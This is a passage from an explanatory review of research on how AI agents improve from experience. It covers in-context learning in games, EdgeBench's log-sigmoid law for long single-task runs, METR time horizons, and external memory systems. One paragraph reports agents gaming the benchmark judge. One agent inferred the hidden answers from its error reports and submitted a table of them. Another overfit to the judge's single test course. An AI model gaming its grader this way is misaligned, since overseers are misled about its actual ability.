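| Reward for single attempts | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Reward across three attempts | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Both copies of the model had seen the same five games, so the difference between them comes from rewarding success across several attempts. Ordinary training accounted for most of the gain in the maze, but it left the model slightly worse than before at Mastermind, where players work out a hidden sequence from feedback on their guesses.

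Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better, mostly on the third attempt, while first-attempt scores improved only modestly and could get worse at 14 billion. AdA showed a similar pattern in a very different system. For this comparison, Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that did best on the third attempt, which probably inflates the third-attempt scores. The agent's memory is also still brief, because a context window of about 32,000 tokens limited it to three attempts, after which it keeps nothing.

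Both AdA and these language models learned by trial and error. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) used recordings instead. Its model has 928 million parameters and learned from 710 million recorded steps on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. The model was trained to predict what an expert would do next, given a shuffled sample of steps from a task and their rewards. The researchers held back 46 tasks for testing.

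With 2,500 expert steps in its context, the model reached 78% to 102% of the expert's score on new tasks in four of the domains. When it started with an empty context and relied on its own attempts, it did about as well as with expert examples in eight of the ten domains, but worse on the two robot manipulation benchmarks. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model is good at using information but still limited at finding it. More experience in memory did not always help. In seven domains, giving the model 4,000 expert steps instead of 500 made no clear difference.

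The model also has separate input and output components for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls, so it can't operate in an entirely new domain, however much it has learned in the other ten. This is a serious obstacle to generality. Language models partly avoid it because text can describe almost any task.

*METTA* (2026) reports better results on one of those difficult benchmarks, Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as opening drawers. The method uses a long memory, and its success rate on families of tasks absent from training exceeded that of earlier methods by up to about 40%. But its internal representations placed the new tasks close to related training tasks, so the transfer may depend on that resemblance. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) explicitly assumes that training and test tasks are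 related, because generalising to arbitrary tasks is unrealistic in practice.

### Agents trained across many games

Another line of work starts by training agents on recordings of people playing commercial video games, often using a model already trained on language and images. These games vary far more than XLand's tasks do. But an agent that plays a thousand games may still fail at a new one, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats transfer to an unseen game as a separate test from playing many games with one set of weights.

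Several agents have shown some transfer of this kind. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video of more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms (for example, 38% instead of 25%) than that of models trained from scratch. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025), trained on over 500 billion tokens, roughly doubled the previous best success rate on open-world Minecraft tasks and came close to first-time human players in unseen 3D web games.

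The most detailed study is Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), which trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, on human play in seven commercial games and three research environments. The resulting agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in those environments. In two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than its predecessor's. People new to those games completed about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft on their first attempt.

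General knowledge from pre-training was not enough for this. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The extra size helped a little, but training on gameplay helped far more. After that training, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a mathematics benchmark and 20% lower on a science benchmark, in relative terms. The SIMA Team calls the loss minor, but it means that training on games did not simply make the agent more general.

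SIMA 2 also lacks most of what made AdA interesting. It has to react quickly, so it keeps only a short memory of what it has done. The human newcomers learned a game's basic mechanics within two or three tasks, so the researchers could use only the newcomers' first attempts as a baseline. But SIMA 2 needed further training to improve in ASKA. One Gemini model set it tasks, another graded its attempts, and the researchers retrained it on the results. By the Gemini grader's standard, it went from passing less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to passing all of them. In a separate experiment, practice in computer-generated city scenes also improved its navigation in most of the natural landscapes tested, though it had not practised in those landscapes.

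## Longer interaction with a single task

AdA's longest episodes lasted about half an hour, and the language models that practised on Wordle and Minesweeper had three attempts at each puzzle. Real projects take much longer. If more interaction makes agents better, an agent that spends a whole day on one hard problem should keep improving, perhaps along a predictable curve. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance tested this in *EdgeBench* (2026) and concluded that the average improvement follows a precise scaling law.

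### A day's work on each task

EdgeBench has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation (searching for a good solution among too many to check), 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics, and 8 games. In one task, the agent must recreate the data analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. On the tasks with recorded human times, experts took an average of 57.2 hours per task and a maximum of 320.

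An agent gets at least 12 hours on a task and two kinds of feedback. It can run tests, simulators and other checks in its own workspace as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which grades it on hidden cases and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The agent has to wait between submissions, as it would with a client or a reviewer. The local checks let the agent explore quickly, and the judge catches mistakes they miss. The system also grades snapshots of the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results.

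Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on every task, for 12 hours each time. With some longer runs and control experiments, this came to about 38,000 hours of interaction. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, counts 402 learning curves per model. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the agents could learn only from the text in their context windows and the files in their workspaces. These are the average scores out of 100, counting the best result an agent had reached so far on each task:

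| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Between the second hour and the twelfth, Opus 4.8 gained 12.3 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.7. Relative to their two-hour scores, four of the five models improved by 32% or 33%, and GLM-5.1 improved by 44%. Better models gained more points but not a larger percentage, so extra time seems to have multiplied what a model could already do. The five models differ in much more than size, so this pattern is not evidence about the effect of parameter count.

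### The log-sigmoid law

Zhu and colleagues found that a "log-sigmoid" fits the average scores very closely. This is a curve that has an S shape when the time axis is logarithmic, so that every doubling of time takes up the same width. Its formula is

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where

- S(t) is the average best-so-far score after t hours of interaction
- S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches
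- t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of that ceiling
- β sets how steep the S is, so a larger β squeezes the progress into a narrower range of times

For example, if S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.82 hours (about 49 minutes) and β = 1, then t_mid / t at two hours is 0.41, and the score is 55 / 1.41 = 39.0. These values are illustrative, not the paper's fit, but they roughly reproduce the scores of Opus 4.8.

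| Hours | Opus 4.8, measured | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.8 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| 24 | – | 53.2 |
| 72 | – | 54.4 |

On this curve, doubling the run from 12 hours to 24 adds 1.7 points, and another 48 hours adds 1.2. Each doubling of time roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. After the first few hours, the error, meaning the points missing from a perfect 100, is about 45 + 45/t, which is a power law with a floor of 45 points that more time cannot remove.

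This supports the weak scaling claim for interaction time, but it gives little reason to expect that time alone will produce new abilities. The ceiling may not be permanent, though. Zhu and colleagues interpret S_max as the score an agent can attain over the period of the fit, and they note that much longer runs might bring new parts of a task within reach.

### Why solved parts might unlock others

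Zhu and colleagues also propose a theory to explain the curve's shape. They treat a task as a network of small units, each worth part of the score. For the coding agent that maintains payments software, one unit might be a working test suite, another a repaired bug, and another a nightly job that finishes on time. Solving some units helps the agent solve others. Once the local database is running, the tests work, and the agent can use them to find bugs.

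Let K_ij measure how much a solved unit j helps the agent solve unit i. The theory assumes that the agent's chance of solving unit i in the next moment is proportional to the total help from all the units it has already solved. If μ_i is unit i's share of the attainable score, the expected growth of the score is therefore

η · Σ μ_i K_ij

where the sum runs over every pair of an unsolved unit i and a solved unit j, and η converts help into progress.

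So far, growth depends on exactly which units the agent has solved. To get a simple curve, the theory assumes that help spreads evenly enough through the network for only the totals to matter. Let x be the solved share of the attainable score, S / S_max. The sum is then proportional to x, the share that provides help, times 1 − x, the share still left to solve:

dx / d log t = β · x(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. The rate of progress is 0.09β when the agent has solved 10% or 90% of what it can, and it peaks at 0.25β when the agent has solved 50%.

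The equation uses the logarithm of time because the theory assumes that harder parts of a task require far more searching. Suppose each level of difficulty takes ten times as much search as the last. An agent that gets through the first level in six minutes then needs an hour for the second and ten hours for the third. The level it reaches therefore grows with log t.

Solving the equation gives

log( x / (1 − x) ) = β · log( t / t_mid )

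The ratio of solved to unsolved score therefore grows as a power of time. With β = 1, it doubles when time doubles. Solving for x and multiplying by S_max gives the law.

Progress on a single task may not follow this curve smoothly, because a task with a few large units will stall and then jump. Averaging over many tasks removes the jumps, but the average follows the same curve only if the tasks reach their halfway points at similar times and progress at similar speeds. For example, suppose half of the tasks are 10% solved and the other half are 90% solved. The average is 50%, for which the equation predicts a rate of 0.25β, but every task is progressing at 0.09β.

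Zhu and colleagues describe this as one mechanism sufficient to produce the law, and list ways it could fail, including bottlenecks, such as a lemma on which a whole proof depends. Nobody can observe the network directly, and the six task areas produced visibly different curves, so it isn't obvious that the tasks are similar enough for the averaging step. The data don't confirm the mechanism, although the theory makes the law plausible.

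### Learning or just trying again

An agent's best score so far can never fall, and it can rise even if the agent learns nothing. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a problem in any given hour has a 72% chance of solving it within 12 hours, even if it forgets everything after each attempt. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared two ways of giving Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. It either worked continuously, keeping its files and feedback history, or made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

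The 6.9-point difference is strong evidence that the agent built on its earlier work, but it does not measure learning alone. A restarted agent loses its half-finished program as well as whatever it learned from writing it, and some of these tasks require thousands of lines of code. A stricter reset comparison would keep the unfinished work and erase only the agent's knowledge of how it got there. The difference could also understate how much the agent learned in total, because each restarted agent still had two hours to learn.

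Another experiment comes close to the stricter version. In a "Ralph loop", the software restarts the agent with an empty context window at least every two hours, but keeps the workspace and has the agent read and update a file of progress notes. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with this loop and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Scores on individual tasks changed far more, with GPT-5.5 rising from 30.2 to 48.8 on a battery-analysis task and falling from 62.5 to 41.7 on a software-architecture task. The small average gains may well be noise, but clearing the conversation did no obvious harm. For these models, most of the useful experience seems to have been in the files, either as notes or as the work itself.

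A longer context window still helped Opus 4.8. On 42 tasks, a window of 1 million tokens beat one of 200,000 by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. The advantage would probably have grown with experience if it came mainly from storing more of that experience, so the agent may have benefited more from seeing more of the task's material at once.

One run of the gravitational-wave task shows how uneven improvement can be. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. It began at 42.8 with a crude but working analysis. The score stalled at 52.3 until the judge's feedback identified the agent's model of the two merging black holes as the largest problem. Recalibrating that model raised the score to 59.7 in about an hour. The agent then left that model unchanged and worked on the remaining errors, finishing at 67.0.

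This looks much more like learning than luck, since the agent used feedback to decide where to search next. But the learning was narrow. Two US detectors, at Hanford and Livingston, had recorded the same gravitational wave. By the end, the agent scored 95.0 on reconstructing the signal at Hanford but only 57.1 at Livingston. Zhu and colleagues note that the agent had gained many of its points through calibration and parameter search, without developing a coherent method for the whole analysis.

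A longer run gives an agent more time to learn the task, but also more time to learn about the judge instead, as some agents did in trials during the benchmark's development. On a fluid dynamics problem, one agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from its reported errors. It then submitted a table of those answers and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. Another agent trained a simulated walker that earned a return of 301.5 on the one random course the judge used, but only about 12 on average over 100 others. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the affected tasks and made the judge harder to exploit, but they acknowledge that these measures don't stop every such strategy.

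### How much the close fit establishes

The log-sigmoid explains at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average 12-hour curve. It also fits 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, though with fewer models. But any flexible S-curve should fit a smooth average that can only rise, and three others fit almost as well. Their typical errors were between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. Only a straight line in log time was clearly worse, at 0.717.

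Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the S-curves fit almost equally well, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because of their theory. The choice matters for longer runs. One of the rivals, the Weibull curve, has the formula

S(t) = S_max · (1 − e^(−(t/λ)^β))

With a ceiling of 52.25, λ = 1.18 hours and β = 0.6, the Weibull curve matches all six of the Opus 4.8 scores above to within about half a point. But it adds only 0.8 points between 12 and 24 hours, half as much as the log-sigmoid illustration. Independent retries can also produce a Weibull curve with β below 1 when some tasks are harder than others, so the shape of the curve can't show that an agent is learning. The restart experiment is much better evidence of learning.

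Zhu and colleagues fitted the law to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12-hour curve with a typical error below one point. This accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because the five models improved by only 2.0 to 4.5 points from the sixth hour to the twelfth, and even a forecast of no further progress would not have been far off. A better test would forecast a period in which much more of the improvement was still to come.

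The choice of tasks may also have helped. The team looked for tasks that no current agent could finish but that allowed continuous improvement, then gave agents detailed feedback. Many real jobs offer no partial credit and have no one to evaluate the work. For example, the coding agent's fix to the nightly job may either work or fail, and nobody may find out which until the end of the quarter.

The biggest gap in the evidence for the joint scaling claim, though, is transfer between tasks. Each run in the main experiment starts without experience from other tasks, and nobody tested whether 12 hours on one optimisation problem made an agent better at another. The law describes how agents improve at a single task. The broad range of tasks shows that this improvement happens in many fields, but not that one agent becomes more general as it works through them.

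### Whether newer models learn faster

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether models are getting better at learning from interaction. A newer model might score higher because it knows more at the start, so they selected 18 tasks on which models had similar first-attempt scores, averaging 6.87 points. They defined learning speed as the average number of points an agent gained in the next two hours. By this measure, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. Learning speed doubled roughly every three months along a trend through the two best models at each release date.

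More frequent submissions don't explain the rise, since only the GPT family's newer models submitted more often. Later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores.

However, similar first attempts don't rule out an advantage in knowledge. Two programmers may both fail at their first attempt to write a compiler, but the one who has read more about compilers will probably recover faster. Measuring progress per hour also favors models that run faster or have fewer interruptions. GPT-5.4 had many more service failures than GPT-5.5 during the long runs.

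The trend can't continue for long on this scale either. A model that starts near 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93, so a gain of 12 points could double only twice more. Newer models improved faster within a task, but that doesn't show that they were larger or that they retained anything afterwards.

### Evidence from other long runs

No independent team appears to have replicated the EdgeBench law or published a detailed critique of it. ByteDance has released 51 of the 134 tasks along with the testing software, so others could try. An average over only 51 tasks would be noisier, making it even harder to tell the competing curves apart.

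Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially. This supports the idea that newer models learn more from practice, but it also suggests that the rapid gains Zhu and colleagues measured in earlier models depended on the setting. On EdgeBench, an agent can keep improving the same piece of work, whereas in a new game it has only the lessons from the last one.

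Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked on a single research problem: finding a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) for training a small language model. Judging by the scores, Opus 4.8's best run had closed about 16% of the gap to the human record after one day and 39% after three. Fable 5 went from about 41% after a day to 82% after almost nine. These are each model's best results on one task, so they neither confirm nor refute a law about averages. But they show that on a particular problem with plenty of room for improvement, an agent may gain much more after the first day than EdgeBench's curve implies.

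Human experts may also improve along a different curve from agents. Zhu and colleagues cite a comparison by Mang and colleagues on a long programming contest, in which agents levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving. They caution that the human results may cover only the early part of an S-curve, before it levels off.

### Why a longer time horizon is not more learning

The best-known measure of AI agents on long tasks is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form,

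P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h / H)^k)

where h is how long the task takes a person, H is the time horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Like the EdgeBench law, this is an S-curve in log time, but time means something different in each formula. In the EdgeBench law, t is how long the agent has been working, and the score rises with it, while in METR's formula, h measures a task's difficulty, and success falls as it increases. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less time, since METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

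The time horizon, or the length of task that new models can complete, has grown quickly. METR (2026) put its doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The four-month figure is close to EdgeBench's three-month doubling, but neither supports the other, because EdgeBench's figure describes how many points new models gain in two hours, not their time horizon.

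A long horizon probably requires some learning within the task. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. But the horizon records only whether the agent succeeded, so it can't show whether a model reached a longer horizon by learning more as it worked or by knowing more when it started.

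A single number also makes the horizon look more exact than it is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that treating the human timings differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that one plausible kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

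Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed.

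Part of that difference may come from what a worker already knows about a project. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer with little background, and it starts each run of an agent independently. The coding agent on its tenth Monday, by contrast, has notes from earlier work. If those notes turned a forty-minute search for the missing database into a one-minute fix, METR's horizon would not reflect the improvement.

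## Keeping experience in an external store

When an agent relies on notes in an external store, the model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the notes and how the agent uses them.

### The life of a stored memory

A record in a full memory system goes through six steps. For the coding agent that spent forty minutes on failing tests, they would look like this:

1. The agent **writes** down what happened. If it records everything, trivia will later compete with the useful notes, and if it records too little, no later step can recover the missing detail.
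2. It **organises** its records, deciding where one event ends and the next begins. The forty minutes might become one entry or six, ideally with a date and a link to the original transcript.
3. It **consolidates** several entries into one that is shorter and more general, such as "check which services the tests need".
4. During a later task, it **retrieves** the entries that look relevant and puts them in its context window.
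5. It **revises** entries when new evidence contradicts them. A note that was always wrong needs correcting, while a note that was right until the team changed databases needs an end date.
6. It **forgets** entries by deleting them, letting them expire or ranking them lower in searches.

If the agent misreads an error message and records the wrong cause, consolidation may turn the mistake into a general rule, and correcting the original entry won't correct the rule. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also distinguishes four conditions for a memory to be useful: the record has to survive, the agent has to find it, the agent has to use it, and using it has to improve the result. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a stored lesson would help in only about 66% of the cases where it should.

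### Turning attempts into strategies

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a store of strategies that an agent extracts from its own successes and failures. After each task, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system then records a few strategies that worked or pitfalls to avoid, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. For example, the coding agent might learn from a failure that a seemingly unused module may still belong to a scheduled job.

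Before the next task, the system converts the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It finds the past experiences with the most similar embeddings and adds their items to the agent's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept the rest of the system simple, so it just adds new items to the store.

They tested the system on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, and SWE-Bench Verified, where they fix real software bugs. These are the success rates in percent:

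| Model | WebArena, no memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | SWE-Bench, no memory | SWE-Bench, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | – | – |

The agents also needed fewer steps. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. But adding failed attempts to an earlier system that stores successful workflows lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%.

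The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but the agent's success rate hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. This is encouraging for real deployments, where nobody grades most of an agent's work.

They also gave the agent five attempts at each shopping task and let the system compare the attempts before writing its lessons. Taking the best of five attempts instead of one raised success by 5.4 points with ReasoningBank and 3.2 points without memory, so the extra computation helped somewhat more when the agent had good lessons in memory.

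The evidence for transfer is thinner. Memory helped all three models on WebArena tasks that span several websites, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only 29 such tasks, so memory added just one or two successes per model. In unfamiliar domains on Mind2Web, another web benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory got 36.6% of individual steps right, up from 31.9%, and completed 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%.

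### Consolidating between sessions

ReasoningBank writes its lessons straight after a task, before it is clear which details will recur. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a fast writer and a slow consolidator, a design inspired by the theory of the hippocampus and neocortex. The writer adds notes after every session without checking the existing ones. Every few sessions, the consolidator rewrites the new notes in a batch with older notes that the agent has recently retrieved. It can search the store and reopen the original transcripts. Old notes in the batch are deleted unless the consolidator includes their content in the rewrite.

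One of their examples comes from ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. The writer had left three notes about moving things to a blue box in the living room or a green box in the bathroom. The next task was to put a living thing in a red box in the kitchen. None of the notes matched this task, and the agent failed after choosing an orange. The consolidated notes used the general term "designated container" and listed outdoors, the greenhouse and the art studio as the usual places to find living things. Using them, the agent found a cherry tree and put it in the right box.

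Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = U(S) + α · ( U(S) − E[U(S′)] )

where U(S) is the agent's average score on a set of tasks when it uses the notes S, S′ is the same set with some entries hidden at random, E is an average over many such random choices, and α sets the weight of the second term. If hiding entries makes no difference, the notes are redundant and the second term adds nothing. If hiding them raises the score, some notes are doing harm and the term becomes negative.

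They then started each agent with an empty store and let it work through a stream of tasks. These are the success rates in percent:

| | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Best rival memory system | 34.1 | 58.4 | 52.0 |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1 | 60.2 | 52.3 |

On ScienceWorld, Auto-Dreamer's final store held about 6,900 tokens, compared with 80,900 for the best competing method. The consolidator was trained only on ScienceWorld, so its good results elsewhere suggest that consolidating is a partly general skill. But on ALFWorld an untrained consolidator following the same procedure reached 59.2%, and training added only 1.0 point, compared with 5.7 on WebArena and 9.7 on ScienceWorld.

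ReasoningBank did much worse in Ye and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. It scored 31.1% on ALFWorld, hardly better than no memory. In a separate test, where every system started from the same prepared notes, it scored 25.0% on ScienceWorld, compared with 29.6% without memory. Ye and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter agent, and a weaker model may write worse strategies or follow them less well. Researchers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, so neither paper's results are neutral.

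Auto-Dreamer fails when generalising removes a detail the agent needs. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The trained consolidator had replaced details of particular places with general advice on examining objects and using light sources, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. The untrained consolidator had kept more of those details.

How often memories are consolidated also matters. On ScienceWorld, consolidating every 10 sessions worked better than after every session or every 20. Too little material makes recurring patterns hard to detect, and too much is hard for the consolidator to process. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites similar problems elsewhere, including evidence that repeated rewriting by language models made memories more useful at first and then less useful, and a finding from *Experience Scaling* that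 excessive compression can harm performance. Keeping the original transcripts, as Auto-Dreamer does, is a sensible precaution even if the agent never searches them directly.

### Scores as the store grows

If experience is a resource that scales, an agent should perform better as it stores more of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, tested this using the U-Mem system with a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the agent between 0 and 1,000 practice tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, then froze the store and measured accuracy on separate questions. Accuracy rose from 37.8% to 52.4%.

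U-Mem's store holds lessons from stronger models as well as from the agent's own practice. When the agent fails a practice question, U-Mem queries a stronger model for the solution. If that model also fails, U-Mem gives it tools, and as a last resort queries Gemini 3 Pro, which stands in for a human expert. U-Mem then compares the failed attempt with the correct one and records the difference. ReasoningBank, which relies on the agent's own attempts, reached 46.4% in the same study, though the two systems also differ in how they choose notes.

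U-Mem's results also show that retrieving more notes doesn't always help. Accuracy was 50.2% when the agent retrieved one note of each type, 52.4% with three, 50.8% with five and 48.8% with ten. When the researchers stopped the system from merging and deleting notes, accuracy fell to 49.2%. Across their benchmarks, U-Mem helped most where the test questions closely resembled the practice questions, with a correlation of 0.89 between similarity and gain. This suggests that the agent became better prepared for familiar tasks more than it became more general.

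A smaller experiment shows a less steady rise. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, built WorldMind, in which a simulated household robot predicts the result of each action. When the prediction turns out wrong, the system writes a rule, for example that the robot must walk to a container before putting anything in it. It also stores workflows from successful tasks. Ren and colleagues limited the store to different sizes:

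| Maximum number of entries | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 48.0 |

The paper attributes the dip at 30 entries to "semantic crowding". Around that point, the store had taken in a cluster of notes from very similar tasks. The robot retrieved only two notes at a time, so these specific notes displaced more basic rules. Letting it retrieve three notes brought the success rate back up to 46.8%.

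This explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. With 250 tasks, the gain from 44.4% to 48.0% is nine more successes, and the dip is the same size. Task order can matter more than that. In five shuffled runs on the basic tasks, a score that gives credit for partial success ranged from 53.3% to 73.3%.

### A proposed scaling law for memory

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a formula to connect these results. It assumes that the resource in shortest supply determines how well an agent with an external store can do:

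ε* − ε∞ ≈ max( a_E · E^(−α_E), a_B · B^(−α_B), a_R · R^(−α_R), a_U · U^(−α_U) )

where

- ε* is the lowest error that any memory policy of a given type can achieve
- ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources
- E is the amount of relevant experience
- B is the capacity of the store
- R is how much stored text the agent may read for each query
- U is the computation available for writing and maintaining the store

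Each resource is measured relative to a reference amount and has its own constant a and exponent α. Suppose the capacity term is 20 percentage points, the experience term is 10, and the other two are 5 each. The excess error is then about 20 points, and more experience does not reduce it. If α_B is 0.5, quadrupling the capacity halves its term to 10 points. The capacity and experience terms are then equal, so adding more capacity does not reduce the error further unless experience also grows.

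This would explain why a memory system can level off and then improve again after its developers change something else. But it is still a hypothesis. The researchers drew the paper's main curves from formulas with constants they chose, and no one has yet measured the exponents for real agents.

The paper derives the capacity exponent for one simple case. Suppose that every query needs exactly one item of knowledge, that all items are the same size, and that the agent stores the K most requested items and always finds them. Let demand for the i-th most popular item be proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1. The share of queries that the store can't answer is then

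Σ_{i>K} p_i ∝ K^(−(s−1))

With s = 1.5, the uncovered share of demand falls as K^(−0.5), so doubling the capacity multiplies it by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, a drop of 29%. Halving it takes four times the capacity. The longer the tail, the less each doubling helps. Doubling halves uncovered demand if s is 2, but removes only 7% of it if s is 1.1. A coding agent that repeatedly meets the same few problems therefore needs only a small store, while an agent that keeps meeting rare ones will gain little from each enlargement.

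Some measurements support the idea that resources limit each other. On the conversation benchmark LoCoMo, letting a system read 2,048 tokens of stored history per question instead of 512 raised its score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history and by 3.8 points when it held all of it. But LoCoMo tests only recall, not whether an agent gets better at its work.

Storing lessons also has to pay for itself. If an agent uses a memory N times, its average cost per use is

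(C_build + C_maintain) / N + C_query

Suppose that turning five accounts of failed tests into one rule uses 30,000 tokens, and the rule then saves 1,000 tokens every Monday. After 30 Mondays, the rule will have saved as many tokens as it took to write, provided the team doesn't change databases before then.

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, propose a similar law for robots. Their system uses GPT-6 Astra with fixed weights. It learns from a few demonstrations and keeps tested skills in a library, along with a record of past failures and repairs. They predict that

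future error = E∞ + A · X^(−α)

teaching needed = D∞ + B · X^(−β)

where E∞ and D∞ are floors, A and B are positive constants, and X is "effective reusable experience". To calculate X, each past experience gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how reliable it is, how much it adds, and how easily the robot can find it and apply it in a new scene. Two robots that have recorded the same number of episodes can therefore have very different values of X.

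Measuring effective experience makes the law more realistic than counting episodes does, but also harder to refute, since a robot's failure to improve could always be blamed on too little effective experience. Nie and colleagues guard against this by fixing the scoring rule in advance and keeping future results out of it. They suggest testing the law by keeping the model and tools fixed over a sequence of tasks and measuring errors and teaching time as effective experience (X) grows.

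### When more experience makes an agent worse

The memory scaling law describes the best possible policy, which can't perform worse on a fixed set of questions when given extra experience, because it could ignore that experience. But actual memory systems can get much worse as experience is added.

The clearest example is in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* itself. The researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter model a memory system called Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, and let it accumulate training dialogues. At several points, they asked it the same 50 questions from IdeaBench, a test of proposing research ideas, and compared its score with that of an agent whose memory they had reset. These are the average differences over three random orders of the dialogues, in percentage points:

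| Training dialogues | Stateful minus reset |
|---|---|
| 64 | +7.1 |
| 128 | −10.4 |
| 256 | −13.9 |

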